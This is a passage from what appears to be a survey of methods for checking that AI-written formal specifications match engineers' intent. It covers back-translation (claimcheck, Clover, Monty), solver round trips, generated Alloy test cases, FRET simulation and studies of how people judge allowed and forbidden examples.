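Lee and Heo counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct test output and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. Expecto succeeded on 103 of 164 basic programming problems and 59 of 127 harder ones, compared with 86 and 24 for the better version of an earlier tool. On 501 methods from real Java programs with known bugs, Expecto produced 42 specifications that accepted the correct behaviour and detected the bug, compared with 14 for the earlier tool. Another 401 accepted the correct behaviour but were too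 weak to detect the bug. Expecto's language cannot refer to Java objects or methods, which limits it on programs of this kind.

FlowCheck is for people who build web apps by prompting an AI and never read the code. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, let users click on parts of the running app to complete the template "When I take [action], these update: [component]". For a shop's promotional code, the resulting constraint is:

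P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

This means every path through the code that runs when the user clicks "Apply" must write a new total derived from the promo box. P can only be 1 (always) or 0 (never). The user doesn't have to read this notation, because FlowCheck draws lines on the app from each action to its effects. A code-analysis engine then checks the constraint without running the app.

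FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not the arithmetic, so a discount of 2% instead of 20% could pass. It also can't check timing or the answers that outside services return. In a study of AI-built apps, Vir and colleagues found 23 failures, of which FlowCheck's language could fully express 11. FlowCheck detected all 30 faults that the team had planted in four other apps, with no false alarms, while the best of three language models found 26. The team had designed the faults to break constraints it had already written, so this result shows that the analysis works, but not that users would think of the right constraints. Language models had trouble with the notation. On one app, between 34% and 100% of the constraints they wrote were valid, depending on the model and the run.

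The language closest to English is Astrogator's Formal Query Language, which Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. Astrogator checks AI-written programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers remotely. A typical query is `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. The query language covers files, users and software packages but not other kinds of configuration, and Astrogator can't verify programs that run shell commands.

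Councilman and colleagues wrote queries for 21 tasks by hand and collected 1,260 programs from six language models. Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 were for a single task, copying a file within the remote machine. These programs copied the file from the controlling computer instead. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both computers held the same file. It can list such assumptions for the user to review, but the evaluation did not include that step.

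### Familiar words with narrower meanings

An engineer may approve a sentence that looks like ordinary English without realising that it has a narrower meaning in the tool. With a formula they can't read, they at least know that they don't understand it. FRET's "when" is one example of a narrower meaning, and FlowCheck's template may be another. "When I apply the code, the total updates" sounds harmless, but the total has to change on every path, so the constraint appears to reject an app that correctly leaves the total unchanged when the code is invalid.

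A central design problem for Councilman and colleagues is how to stop users from wrongly believing that a query matches their intent. They argue that nobody should need specialist knowledge to see how the query differs from the original description. A user who asks for numpy, a Python library, sees "install numpy" in the query. The package is called python3-numpy on Debian, a version of Linux, but a database that experts maintain supplies that name. Where a description is ambiguous, the query has to specify one meaning in plain words. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" does not identify the computers involved, and none of the six language models that Councilman and colleagues tried guessed the ones they had meant. A query would include "remote" or "controller", so a user can notice if the word is wrong.

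This works well for the names of things, provided the database is right, but less well for words such as "if". One task was to create a file if it did not already exist, and another was to restart a computer if necessary. Astrogator accepted seven programs that overwrote the file or restarted the computer every time, because the queries did not rule out extra actions when the condition was false. Even without knowing Ansible, most users would surely have taken "if it does not exist" to mean that an existing file would not be overwritten.

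Councilman and colleagues suggest reading such a query as if it ended with "otherwise do not modify" the file. That would fix these seven cases, but practitioners in the survey of conditionals did not read every "if" as "only if", so the default would mislead people in other cases. Having no default may be safer. Astrogator's language already has an "otherwise" clause and FRET has a timing field, and a tool could require them in every sentence. The sentences would be longer, but the engineer could see which meaning the language model chose.

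## Translating the model back into English

A readable notation helps only if the AI system writes the formal model in it from the start. Many formal models exist only in ordinary logic or in the language of a particular verifier. For these, an engineer can use back-translation, in which an AI system writes a plain-English account of the formal model from the model alone. Once the formaliser has written the model, the process has two steps:

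1. A language model reads the formal model, but not the requirement, and describes in English what it guarantees.
2. The engineer, or a second language model acting as a judge, compares the description with the requirement and looks for differences in meaning.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, built a tool of the same name that automates both steps. One of their examples is a Dafny function called remove_front. The requirement is to remove the front element from an array a and return the resulting array c. The contract, which is the specification of a single function, has two lines:

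`requires a.Length > 0`
`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

The "requires" line is an assumption about the input, and the "ensures" line is a guarantee about the result. Dafny counts positions from zero, and a slice stops just before its second number, so a[0..a.Length - 1] is the array without its last element. For the input [7, 8, 9], the contract specifies [7, 8], but the engineer wants [8, 9], so the slice should have been a[1..].

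The describing model wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one". The judge compared this with the other English text, which was about removing the first element, and reported the difference. Because both texts were in English, an engineer who had never seen Dafny could also have spotted it.

### Why the describing model must not see the requirement

A language model that has read the requirement "removes the front element" may describe a contract as doing that even when it doesn't. Telling the model to ignore the requirement might not prevent this, so claimcheck withholds the requirement from the model that describes the contract. Amster and colleagues tested this precaution by giving that model the requirement too. The share of faulty specifications that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the judge accepted at least as many of the faithful ones.

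This is a form of anchoring, in which something a judge has already seen biases its verdict. Amster and colleagues cite studies in which model judges favoured answers because of their position or because the judge had written them. In another study they cite, seeing an earlier score affected a judge's own score even when the earlier score carried no information.

The result also depends on what the judge sees. In a variant of claimcheck, the judge received the formal text along with the description, so that it could check one against the other. This lowered the overall score in every language tested. The judge caught at least as many faulty specifications, but it also rejected more faithful ones. Someone who minds a missed fault much more than a false alarm might still prefer the variant.

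### Testing claimcheck on 3,234 pairs

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. It covers Dafny contracts (362 pairs) and mathematical statements in the proof checkers Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The mathematical statements come from a collection of competition problems. Researchers usually build such a benchmark by taking correct pairs and introducing errors into some of them. A judge could then score well by detecting which texts look edited, without understanding any of them.

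To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also made 1,029 edits that leave the meaning unchanged. These make up almost a third of the pairs, and a good judge should accept them. Dafny proved each rewritten contract equivalent to the original, and Lean did the same for its statements. For Isabelle and Rocq, the team used only rewrites that are valid for any statement, such as replacing P with "not not P".

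A function that swaps two integers illustrates the kinds of pair in the Dafny part. X and Y are the integers' starting values, and x and y are their final values.

| Version | Requirement | Contract | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers | x = Y; y = X | faithful |
| Harmless rewrite | Swap two integers | both guarantees joined by "and" | faithful |
| Damaged contract | Swap two integers | as the original, but only for X = 0 | faulty |
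| Damaged contract and program | Swap two integers | x = X; y = Y | faulty |
| Damaged requirement | Assign the second integer to the first | as the original | faulty |

All 182 faulty Dafny contracts had programs that passed verification.

The main comparison was with a direct judge, a single call to a language model that is given the requirement and the formal text together and answers yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in both methods, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions. Because claimcheck's judge also had a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, Amster and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the same list to a second, "informed" version of the direct judge.

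Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the method accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs that it caught. Guessing would score about 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed direct judge | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the formal text shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
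| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The gain is 8.2 to 9.8 points over the direct judge and 4.2 to 6.0 over the informed one, so about half of the apparent benefit came from the list, which is easy to add to an ordinary prompt.

Two further tests help to explain the rest. In one, Amster and colleagues removed the description and had the judge compare the requirement with the formal text, using claimcheck's own prompt. The judge scored 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than when it saw both the description and the formal text, and lower than the informed direct judge in every language, so the improvement came from the description and not from the wording of the prompt. In the other test, they left some of the benchmark's harmless rewrites off the list. This changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not helping merely because it contained the answers.

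### What the rates mean for 1,000 contracts

On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts and caught 94.5% of the faulty ones. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are faulty, and the tool performs as it did on the benchmark:

- It flags about 95 of the 100 faulty contracts and misses 5 or 6.
- It also flags 8.3% of the 900 faithful contracts, which is about 75.
- The engineer therefore has about 169 flagged contracts to examine, and 56% of them are really faulty.

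Of the roughly 831 contracts that the tool accepts, fewer than one in 100 is faulty, compared with one in ten at the start. The informed direct judge would flag about 222 contracts and miss about eight faulty ones. Back-translation would give the engineer about 50 fewer contracts to examine and would catch two more faults.

The choice is harder on Lean. The informed direct judge caught 95.9% of the faulty statements, while claimcheck caught only 88.4%. With the same mixture of 1,000, claimcheck would cut the false alarms from about 265 to about 113, but it would miss about 12 faulty statements instead of four. Its average score is higher only because it accepts more faithful statements. If a missed fault could injure someone, the informed direct judge could be the better choice despite its lower average.

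These calculations assume that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. That is doubtful for Isabelle and Rocq, where 92% and 83% of the faulty statements are negations of correct ones. Amster and colleagues call negation the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch. The faults in Dafny and Lean are more varied.

### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges, but only for the variant in which the judge also sees the formal text. GPT-5.6 Luna improved on a plain direct call by 18.6 to 25.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6.2 to 27.5 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the three, improved by only 0.6 to 3.9 points and ended within a point of its own informed direct call in every language, so the extra step made practically no difference for it.

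Hiding the formal text might have helped Gemini, as it did Claude Sonnet, but the experiment did not test this. Even so, one informed call to Gemini scored between 92.2 and 95.6, higher than claimcheck with Claude Sonnet in all four languages. Someone who wants an automatic verdict may therefore gain more by choosing a better judge than by adding a back-translation. However, scores this high leave little room for any method to show an advantage, and differences between methods might reappear on harder material.

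The description also lets an engineer who cannot read the formal text compare the model with what he or she had in mind. A yes from a strong judge gives the engineer nothing to check. This matters most when the requirement is ambiguous. In the earlier example of removing duplicates, a judge could reasonably accept a contract for either reading, but the engineer may see at once that "keeps only the numbers that occur once" is the wrong one.

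### Clover, an early version

The idea behind claimcheck is several years old. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to check 60 textbook Dafny programs, each with an English description and a contract. In one check, GPT-4 wrote a new description from the contract alone, and a separate call decided whether it meant the same thing as the original. GPT-4 had three chances to write a description that matched.

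This check accepted all 60 correct programs but caught only 24 of 60 deliberately weakened contracts. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information unless the two descriptions contradicted each other. The check caught 108 of 180 faulty variants (60%) across the three kinds that claimcheck's benchmark later reused. On almost the same variants, claimcheck caught 94.5%, but it also raised some false alarms.

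Another of Clover's checks worked in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the English description, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the original. This caught all 60 weakened contracts, because the proof fails if one contract is even slightly weaker than the other. But it also rejected nine of the 60 correct programs, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny code.

Clover accepted a program only if it passed six checks, some of which compared the code with the description or the contract. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs and none of 240 faulty variants. When each check had ten attempts and needed to succeed only once, Clover accepted 52 correct programs and still no faulty ones. But with the extra attempts, back-translation on its own caught only 13 of the weakened contracts instead of 24. An engineer who keeps asking for new descriptions until one matches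 the requirement would weaken the check in the same way.

### A round trip checked by a solver

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a language model to turn a rule into a formula, describe the formula in English and then turn that description into a second formula. None of the three calls has any memory of the others. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, so no model has to judge whether two English texts agree.

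They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they weren't equivalent, a language model looked for the first step that had lost meaning, repaired it and redid the later steps. After up to three repairs, the formulas were equivalent for 79% to 86% of the rules.

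GPT-5.2 diagnosed faults poorly. It attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic and 97% for wildlife. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife. Much of GPT-5.2's bias toward the first translation came from the prompt, which told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault.

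Agreement does not prove that a formula is faithful, because both formulas can leave out the same thing. Suppose an engineer wants the valve to open at the moment the pressure exceeds the limit, and the formaliser writes C = G(p → F v), which sets no deadline. C might be described as "whenever the pressure is over the limit, the valve opens then or later". A language model would probably turn that sentence back into C, and the solver would correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent. The first translation lost the deadline, and the later steps could not restore it. The engineer could catch the error by reading "or later", so the description is most useful when the engineer sees it.

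Disagreement is also weak evidence that a formula is faulty. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that passed the check, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The sample is far too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that many failures arise in the description or the second formula rather than the original. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even formulas that pass need independent expert review before use in a safety-critical system.

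### Comparing clause by clause

A judge may overlook a missing condition if it has to give one verdict on a whole text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) therefore has the judge compare the texts clause by clause. Its tool, Monty, works on contracts for Java methods. One LLM call describes the contract in English, and another checks whether every clause of the requirement appears in the description and every clause of the description has a basis in the requirement. The judge gives a score from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a full match. Monty averages eight scores and discards any contract whose average is below 0.6.

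In one example, a Java method inserts an element into a list at a given index. The requirement is that, if the index is valid, the inserted element is at that index afterwards. A valid index can equal the length of the list, because the method can add an element at the end. One candidate contract covered only indexes less than the length, so it guaranteed nothing about adding at the end. Its English description included the words "less than the list size", the judge noticed the missing case, and the contract scored 0.525.

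Liu and colleagues compared several methods on contracts that a language model had written for their test problems. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen correct contract higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Description compared as a whole | 0.610 |
| Direct judge | 0.622 |
| Description compared clause by clause | 0.618 |
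| The same, with information about the Java method | 0.659 |

All of these scores are low. Back-translation with a simple comparison did slightly worse than a direct judge, and comparing clauses helped only when the judge also had the method's documentation and other context. Even then, the full method was not the best on every dataset. These results are less encouraging than claimcheck's, perhaps because a language model's own mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones.

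### Mathesis, where the round trip lost

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, also compared a direct judge with back-translation, and the direct judge performed better. They tested both methods on problems from China's university entrance examination. Language models had translated the problems into Lean, and people had labelled each translation as faithful or not. They used DeepSeek-V3 for every role in the comparison.

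The direct judge accepted all the faithful statements, but only 73% of the statements it accepted were faithful. Of the statements back-translation accepted, 93% were faithful, but it rejected half of all the faithful ones. The direct judge scored 0.85 on F1, a standard measure that penalizes both kinds of error, and back-translation scored 0.65.

F1 treats the two percentages as equally important, and an engineer may not. The table shows what the methods would accept from a collection with 100 faithful statements, along with a third method, LeanScorer, that Yu and colleagues developed:

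| Method | Faithful statements accepted | Faulty statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 100 | about 37 |
| Back-translation | 50 | about 4 |
| LeanScorer | 89 | about 6 |

Back-translation was much better than the direct judge for someone who wants to keep faulty statements out and can redo the rejected ones. LeanScorer, which uses no back-translation, was the best compromise. It lists the conditions and conclusions of the original problem, and a model compares each one with the Lean text. Breaking the comparison into parts seems able to provide much of the benefit of a round trip.

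The findings of Liu and colleagues still conflict with those from claimcheck, where back-translation reduced false alarms instead of causing them. The instructions may partly explain this, since claimcheck gave its models a list of differences to ignore, whereas Liu and colleagues found that models without such guidance overreacted to differences in phrasing. But the two studies also used different models and different kinds of fault, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Organisations that plan to rely on back-translation should test it on their own specifications and models.

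### What the English can hide

Back-translation into English can reintroduce the vagueness that the formal model was meant to remove. All four readings of the valve requirement could be translated as "when the pressure exceeds the limit, the valve opens". That sentence matches the original almost word for word, so a judge and most engineers would accept it, whichever formula it came from. A useful translation has to be more precise than the requirement and spell out when the valve has to open.

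In a similar case from Monty's Java example, one candidate contract compared the stored element with the inserted one in a way that causes an error if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no value". The description used the natural wording, that the element "equals the inserted element", and the judge gave the contract a perfect score of 1. Monty found the problem only because it also ran the contract on test inputs.

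Extra precision makes the description look different from the requirement. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the two, and it often classed a description as stricter than the requirement when the description was only wordier. A judge that accepts added detail will raise fewer of these false alarms, but it may also miss an incorrect detail.

The describing model can also make mistakes. In the Texas traffic rules, Claude traced 21% of the disagreements it diagnosed to the English description. A recurring error was to restate an exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. An engineer who read such a description might reject a correct formula. A description that makes a faulty formula look correct is more dangerous, because the engineer would have no reason to look further.

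Fixed rules could replace the language model at this step. *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models* (Guta and Kusper, 2025) describes a prototype that does this for UML, a widely used family of diagrams for designing software. A language model draws the diagrams from written requirements, and a program with fixed templates turns the diagrams back into English for the author of the requirements to check. The same diagram always gives the same text, so the author does not have to trust a second language model.

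The text was hard to use, though. For an online shop, the requirement "Add item to cart with quantity" came back as a long list of data fields and links between them. The requirements to recalculate totals and to check stock on every cart update came back as the same paragraph. It mentioned an operation called validateStock but not when it should run, so the author could not tell whether the design met the requirement. Guta and Kusper concluded that mechanical translation is not enough, even when the sentences read well, and that their tool is not ready for practical use.

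All of this is likely to be harder for long specifications. Claimcheck's benchmark consists of single contracts and single theorem statements, Monty handles one statement about one method at a time, and Amrollahi and colleagues translate each rule separately, even where a law refers to other sections. Real specifications contain many parts that affect one another. A description of the whole might be too long to read carefully. If each part is described separately, every description could be correct and the engineer could still miss what the parts allow together.

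The largest gap in the evidence is whether people catch more faults when they read a back-translation than when they read the formula. The studies of claimcheck, Clover, Monty and Mathesis did not measure this because they used language models to compare the texts, and Guta and Kusper did not test their tool with users. The English versions in the capture-the-flag experiment did not help, but they followed the formula more closely than a good back-translation needs to. An engineer may also be anchored in much the same way as a language model. Someone who has just written "removes the front element" could easily skim a description of the wrong slice and see what they expected.

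## Showing examples of what the model allows and forbids

An engineer can also check a formal model by looking at particular cases instead of a description of the whole rule. A case is one run of a system, or one arrangement of objects, with every detail filled in. These details remove the ambiguity of a statement like "the valve opens." For example, a run might show the pressure exceeding the limit at step 5 and the valve opening at step 9.

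A solver treats every detail of a case as an unknown and searches for values that make a formula true. It returns an allowed case when the formula is the specification and a forbidden case when the formula is the specification's negation. A near miss is a forbidden case that differs from an allowed one in very few details, ideally just one.

Negating a whole specification tends to produce nonsense. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, explain that the result may break several rules at once, including basic ones about what kinds of object exist. They negate one rule at a time. If a specification consists of rules R1, R2 and R3, the solver looks for a case that satisfies R1 and R3 but breaks R2, so the reader has only one violation to find. This works only if the rules are independent, because no such case exists if R1 and R3 together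 imply R2.

### A valve that opens an hour late

The table shows four runs that a solver could produce for reading C of the valve requirement, G(p → F v), with each step lasting one second. For each run, it lists every step at which the pressure is over the limit or the valve is open.

| Run | Pressure over the limit | Valve open | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | allowed |
| 2 | step 5 | step 5 | allowed |
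| 3 | step 5 | step 3,605 | allowed |
| 4 | step 5 | never | forbidden |

In run 3 the valve opens an hour late. An engineer who wanted prompt relief would reject that run without needing to know what F means, and would discover that the specification is too weak. Runs 3 and 4 are a near-miss pair because they differ only at step 3,605. Comparing them shows that C depends on whether the valve ever opens afterwards, not on how soon.

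Forbidden examples expose the opposite error, a model that is too strict. Suppose the engineer would accept a delay of one second, but the formaliser wrote A, which requires the valve to be open at the same step. This engineer would accept every run that A allows, so allowed examples would never reveal the problem, but a forbidden run in which the valve opens at step 6 would.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Requirements Formalization* that a single trace is often easier to judge than a whole specification. Participants in *Little Tricky Logic* had to work out whether the formula allowed each trace, but here the solver does that. The engineer only has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable, which requires knowledge of the system but not of logic. However, Mendoza and colleagues warn that a trace with many variables can be hard to judge.

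### Diagrams of instances in Alloy

Alloy is a specification language that describes a system as sets of objects and relations between them. Its tool searches for instances, which are arrangements that satisfy a specification, up to a size limit that the user sets. It draws each instance as a diagram of boxes and arrows.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) uses a model of a university in which a person can be a professor, a student, both or neither. One requirement is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The most common mistake among Cunha and Macedo's own students was to write that no professor is enrolled in any course, because some of them assumed that a professor can't also be a student. This specification is too strong because it bars professors who are also students, and too weak because it allows people who are neither to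 enroll. A diagram with an arrow from an unlabelled person to a course would make the second error obvious.

But someone has to look at new diagrams every time the model changes. Cunha and Macedo therefore recommend collecting test cases before anyone writes the specification. Positive cases satisfy the requirement and negative cases break it, and Alloy can rerun them all after each change. Domain experts can help define the cases, but writing them in Alloy is slow and error-prone, so Cunha and Macedo tested whether GPT-5 could write them.

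### Test cases written by GPT-5

The study used four small teaching models with 43 requirements in total. Each requirement had a correct formalisation, which GPT-5 did not see, and wrong ones that students had submitted over the years. GPT-5 read each requirement and the surrounding Alloy model, then wrote three positive and three negative cases for it.

Of the 258 cases, 247 (96%) were valid, meaning that they were grammatical, obeyed the earlier requirements and agreed with the correct formalisation. Two repeat runs gave similar results. The share of valid cases fell to 79% when the prompt included one worked test case instead of five, and to 46% when it included none. Most of that drop came from Alloy syntax errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81% with the full prompt.

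GPT-5 wrote 30 invalid cases over the three runs. Eleven contained the same small syntax error and five broke an earlier requirement. The other 14 got the meaning wrong, and 13 of those were negative cases that the correct formalisation allows:

- Nine concerned "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together.
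- Three concerned a rule about which posts users "can" see on a social network. GPT-5 read "can" as "must" and marked a case as forbidden because a user did not see an advertisement.
- One wrongly assumed that a professor who was also a student could not work on a project.

An engineer who saw a case marked "forbidden" in which one professor teaches another could correct the first of these misreadings. If nobody looks at the cases, they may do harm, because GPT-5 misread "colleagues" and "can" in all three runs, and a specification written by the same model could easily contain the same mistakes and pass the tests.

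Cunha and Macedo also measured how many of the students' wrong formalisations the cases failed to detect, on average per requirement:

| Cases per requirement | Wrong formalisations missed |
|---|---|
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 38.1% |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | 17.0% |
| 3 positive, 3 negative | 9.9% |
| 4 positive, 4 negative | 7.5% |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 6.4% |

The last figure is probably optimistic for everyday use because it covers only the 35 requirements for which all ten cases were valid, which leaves out requirements that GPT-5 misread. For 30 of those 35 requirements, at least one wrong formalisation passed all ten cases.

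Choosing the right cases matters more than having many. An exhaustive search showed that, for most requirements, two positive and two negative cases are enough to catch every wrong formalisation in the collection. But Cunha and Macedo doubt that even an expert could pick those four without knowing the mistakes in advance.

### Stepping through a run

Diagrams of instances suit structures such as courses and enrolments. For requirements about timing, an engineer can step through a run, for example in FRET's interactive simulator. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) presents the simulator as a way to ensure that the formulas capture what the user intended. In this kind of simulation, the engineer sets the value of each variable at each step, and the program checks whether the formula holds.

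If the pressure is over the limit from step 5 to step 8, the "upon … immediately" version of the valve requirement still holds when the valve opens at step 5 and closes at step 6. An engineer who tried this example would see that the valve can close while the pressure is still over the limit, and could then switch to "whenever".

The weakness of this kind of simulator is that it evaluates only what the user enters, so the engineer has to think of closing the valve early. A solver can produce a case that nobody had thought of. The closest evidence is Hurley and colleagues' game experiment, in which people who drew their own runs and had software check them were not significantly more accurate than those who just read the specification.

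A short simulation also can't show a violation of C. If it stops at step 20 with the valve still closed, the valve might open at step 21. To display run 4, a tool has to mark the final state as repeating forever.

### Animation for domain experts

An animator runs the formal model itself. At each step it lists the events the model permits, the user picks one, and the display shows the new state. If several events are possible, the user can see what the model leaves open. Developers can add a picture of the system, so a railway engineer sees trains on a track instead of a list of variables.

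Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021), in *Validation Obligations*, report two projects that used ProB, a tool that animates models and checks them automatically. One project formalised the principles document for hybrid level 3 of the European train control system, which combines trackside detectors with positions that trains report by radio. The work uncovered around 40 issues in the document and led to corrections in both the document and the team's own model. Mashkoor and colleagues found pictures of the model "extremely useful" for helping domain experts understand and correct the issues.

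The other project modelled a car's exterior lights and speed control. People with no background in formal methods could examine the running model and check, for example, that the indicators blinked as they expected. Written scenarios can guide such a session. In *Behavior Driven Formal Modelling*, Snook uses them to drive the animation while domain experts assess the results.

The train case is encouraging because the faults were in the source document, so a model that faithfully reproduced them would have passed any comparison with the written requirements. However, Mashkoor and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 issues were found by animation rather than by writing the model or checking it automatically. The case shows that pictures can bring domain experts into the discussion of a formal model, but not how many faults those experts would find by watching an animation of it.

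### Minimal, typical and boundary examples

People look at only a few examples. Dyer and colleagues recorded how students on a formal methods course used a tool that shows them. When students looked at more than one example, they looked at a median of five and rarely more than 12. If the first few are uninformative, the engineer may stop before reaching a useful one.

**Minimal examples** contain only what the specification requires. They are short but can be uninteresting. The minimal run for C is run 1, in which nothing happens. To get run 3, a tool has to add to its query the conditions that the pressure is over the limit at step 5 and that the valve stays closed until step 3,605.

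Minimal examples can also narrow people's attention. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues gave students a model of a program that frees unused memory. The program failed when memory cells referred to one another in a circle, and the students had to write a rule that banned all such circles. One group of 35 students saw only the smallest failing cases, which drew attention to a cell that referred to itself, while another group of 25 saw only the largest.

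In the first group, 28 of the 35 students gave up on the smallest cases and went back to Alloy's usual output. Three of the remaining seven wrote a correct rule, and three banned only cells that refer to themselves. Ten of the 25 students shown the largest cases also gave up on them, and only two of the other 15 wrote a correct rule. Those cases also contained longer circles, but Danas and colleagues think the loops from a cell to itself drew the students' attention. Too few students stayed to the end for the success rates to mean much, but the number who left suggests that neither kind of example should be the only one offered.

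An earlier thesis, Danas (2016), *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, found some benefit from minimal examples. Online workers had to find the faulty part of a specification. On a set of grading rules, they needed an average of 2.5 attempts with minimal examples and 3.6 with ordinary ones. On a harder specification for an address book, there was no significant difference. Some people liked minimal examples because they left out irrelevant details, while others felt more confident with larger ones.

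**Typical examples** show the system working normally. They can reveal a model so strong that it forbids ordinary operation, but they are little help in detecting one that is too weak. Run 2 is typical, and both A and C allow it, so an engineer's approval of it does not settle whether there is a deadline. Readers in the capture-the-flag experiment already seemed to look for one good case and stop, and showing typical examples would encourage that habit.

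**Boundary examples** lie close to the line between allowed and forbidden behavior. If the pressure exceeds the limit only at step 5 and the valve opens only once, A allows the valve to open at step 5 but not at step 6. C allows it to open arbitrarily late, so an engineer who asked for the latest permitted opening would learn that there isn't one.

The dissertation *Debugging Relational Declarative Models with Discriminating Examples* bases its examples on guesses about how a model might be wrong. The mistake may be near the border between what the model allows and forbids, or the model may be stronger or weaker than the engineer meant. Its case study is an Alloy model of a classic problem about processes that share resources. Alloy experts wrote the model, and it shipped with the tool for several years with a bug in it. *CompoSAT* selects a set of examples by how much of the specification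 they cover together, instead of leaving the choice to the solver.

### Do forbidden examples help people?

Dyer and colleagues recruited 848 people online. Each explored about a dozen examples of a hidden set of rules and then classified eight new cases as allowed or forbidden. One set of rules described a dinner among imaginary creatures called blobs: exactly two blobs cook, each has at most one child, a cook's child must also cook, and no blob is its own ancestor. Some people saw 12 allowed examples, one at a time. For others, every third example was forbidden and labelled as such.

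On the dinner rules, people who saw only allowed examples classified 69% of the cases correctly on the first attempt, compared with 84% for those who also saw forbidden ones. On two other sets of rules, scores were also higher with forbidden examples (77% versus 69%, and 76% versus 72%), but neither difference was significant. Showing three or six allowed examples on one screen instead of one made almost no difference.

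Pairing each forbidden example with a very similar allowed one had mixed effects. People who saw these pairs, and could press a button to switch between the two examples, did worse on a simple set of rules than people who saw only allowed examples. On the most complex of the three sets, which concerned spaceship routes, they had the best scores of any group, though the differences were not significant. Six students who knew Alloy thought aloud while they worked, and the two with paired examples found rules faster and with less frustration. It seems reasonable to use these pairs when a case has so many details that the reader can't tell which one matters.

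When rules are complex, people may do only about as well as they would by guessing. A fourth set of rules described a town with homes, workplaces, roads and bike paths. Online participants saw allowed and forbidden examples together, but classified only 45% of the cases correctly on the first attempt and 55% on the second.

The participants in these experiments had to discover rules they had never seen. An engineer's task is easier in one respect, because the engineer already knows what the system should do and only has to notice a case that conflicts with it. None of the participants judged a model of a system they had designed, so the scores can't predict how often engineers would notice such a case.

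### What a set of examples leaves open

A finite set of examples cannot determine what a system may do in an endless run. Suppose the engineer agrees with the verdicts on all four valve runs after deciding that an hour's delay is acceptable. C gives those verdicts, but so does a specification that requires the valve to open within 10,000 seconds. Showing a longer delay would rule out that specification, but not one with a later deadline. Limits on size cause a similar problem in Alloy. If the smallest faulty arrangement needs six people and the search stops at five, Alloy will not show it.

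Examples can also show only the concepts that the model contains. The valve model has one variable for the pressure and one, v, for the valve. If v means that the controller has told the valve to open, no run can show a valve that received the command and stuck. The engineer might still ask what happens when the valve sticks, but nothing in the run prompts the question. Animation may help, because a picture of the equipment can remind an expert of parts that the model leaves out.

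People may also approve a case without studying it. In one of Danas's experiments, online workers spent about a minute and a half on each task, which Danas took as a sign that they weren't reading the examples carefully. In another, people judged cases by what they knew of real phone books rather than by the specification. For an engineer, knowledge of the real system is the right standard, but familiarity also makes it easy to see the expected behaviour and overlook an odd detail.

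In one of Dyer and colleagues' experiments, 30 of 224 participants inferred rules from the blobs' positions on the screen, although the software had chosen those positions only for layout. A tool that shows examples therefore has to make clear which parts of the picture belong to the model.

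## Asking the engineer questions that separate competing readings

An example wastes the engineer's attention if every plausible reading gives the same verdict on it, as readings A and C do when the valve opens in the same step as the excess pressure. A tool can choose better examples if it keeps several candidate models and looks for cases on which they disagree:

1. The formaliser writes several candidate models of one requirement.
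2. A solver finds a case that some candidates allow and others forbid.
3. The engineer says whether the case is acceptable.
4. The tool discards every candidate that disagrees with the engineer, then returns to the second step until the remaining candidates all mean the same thing.

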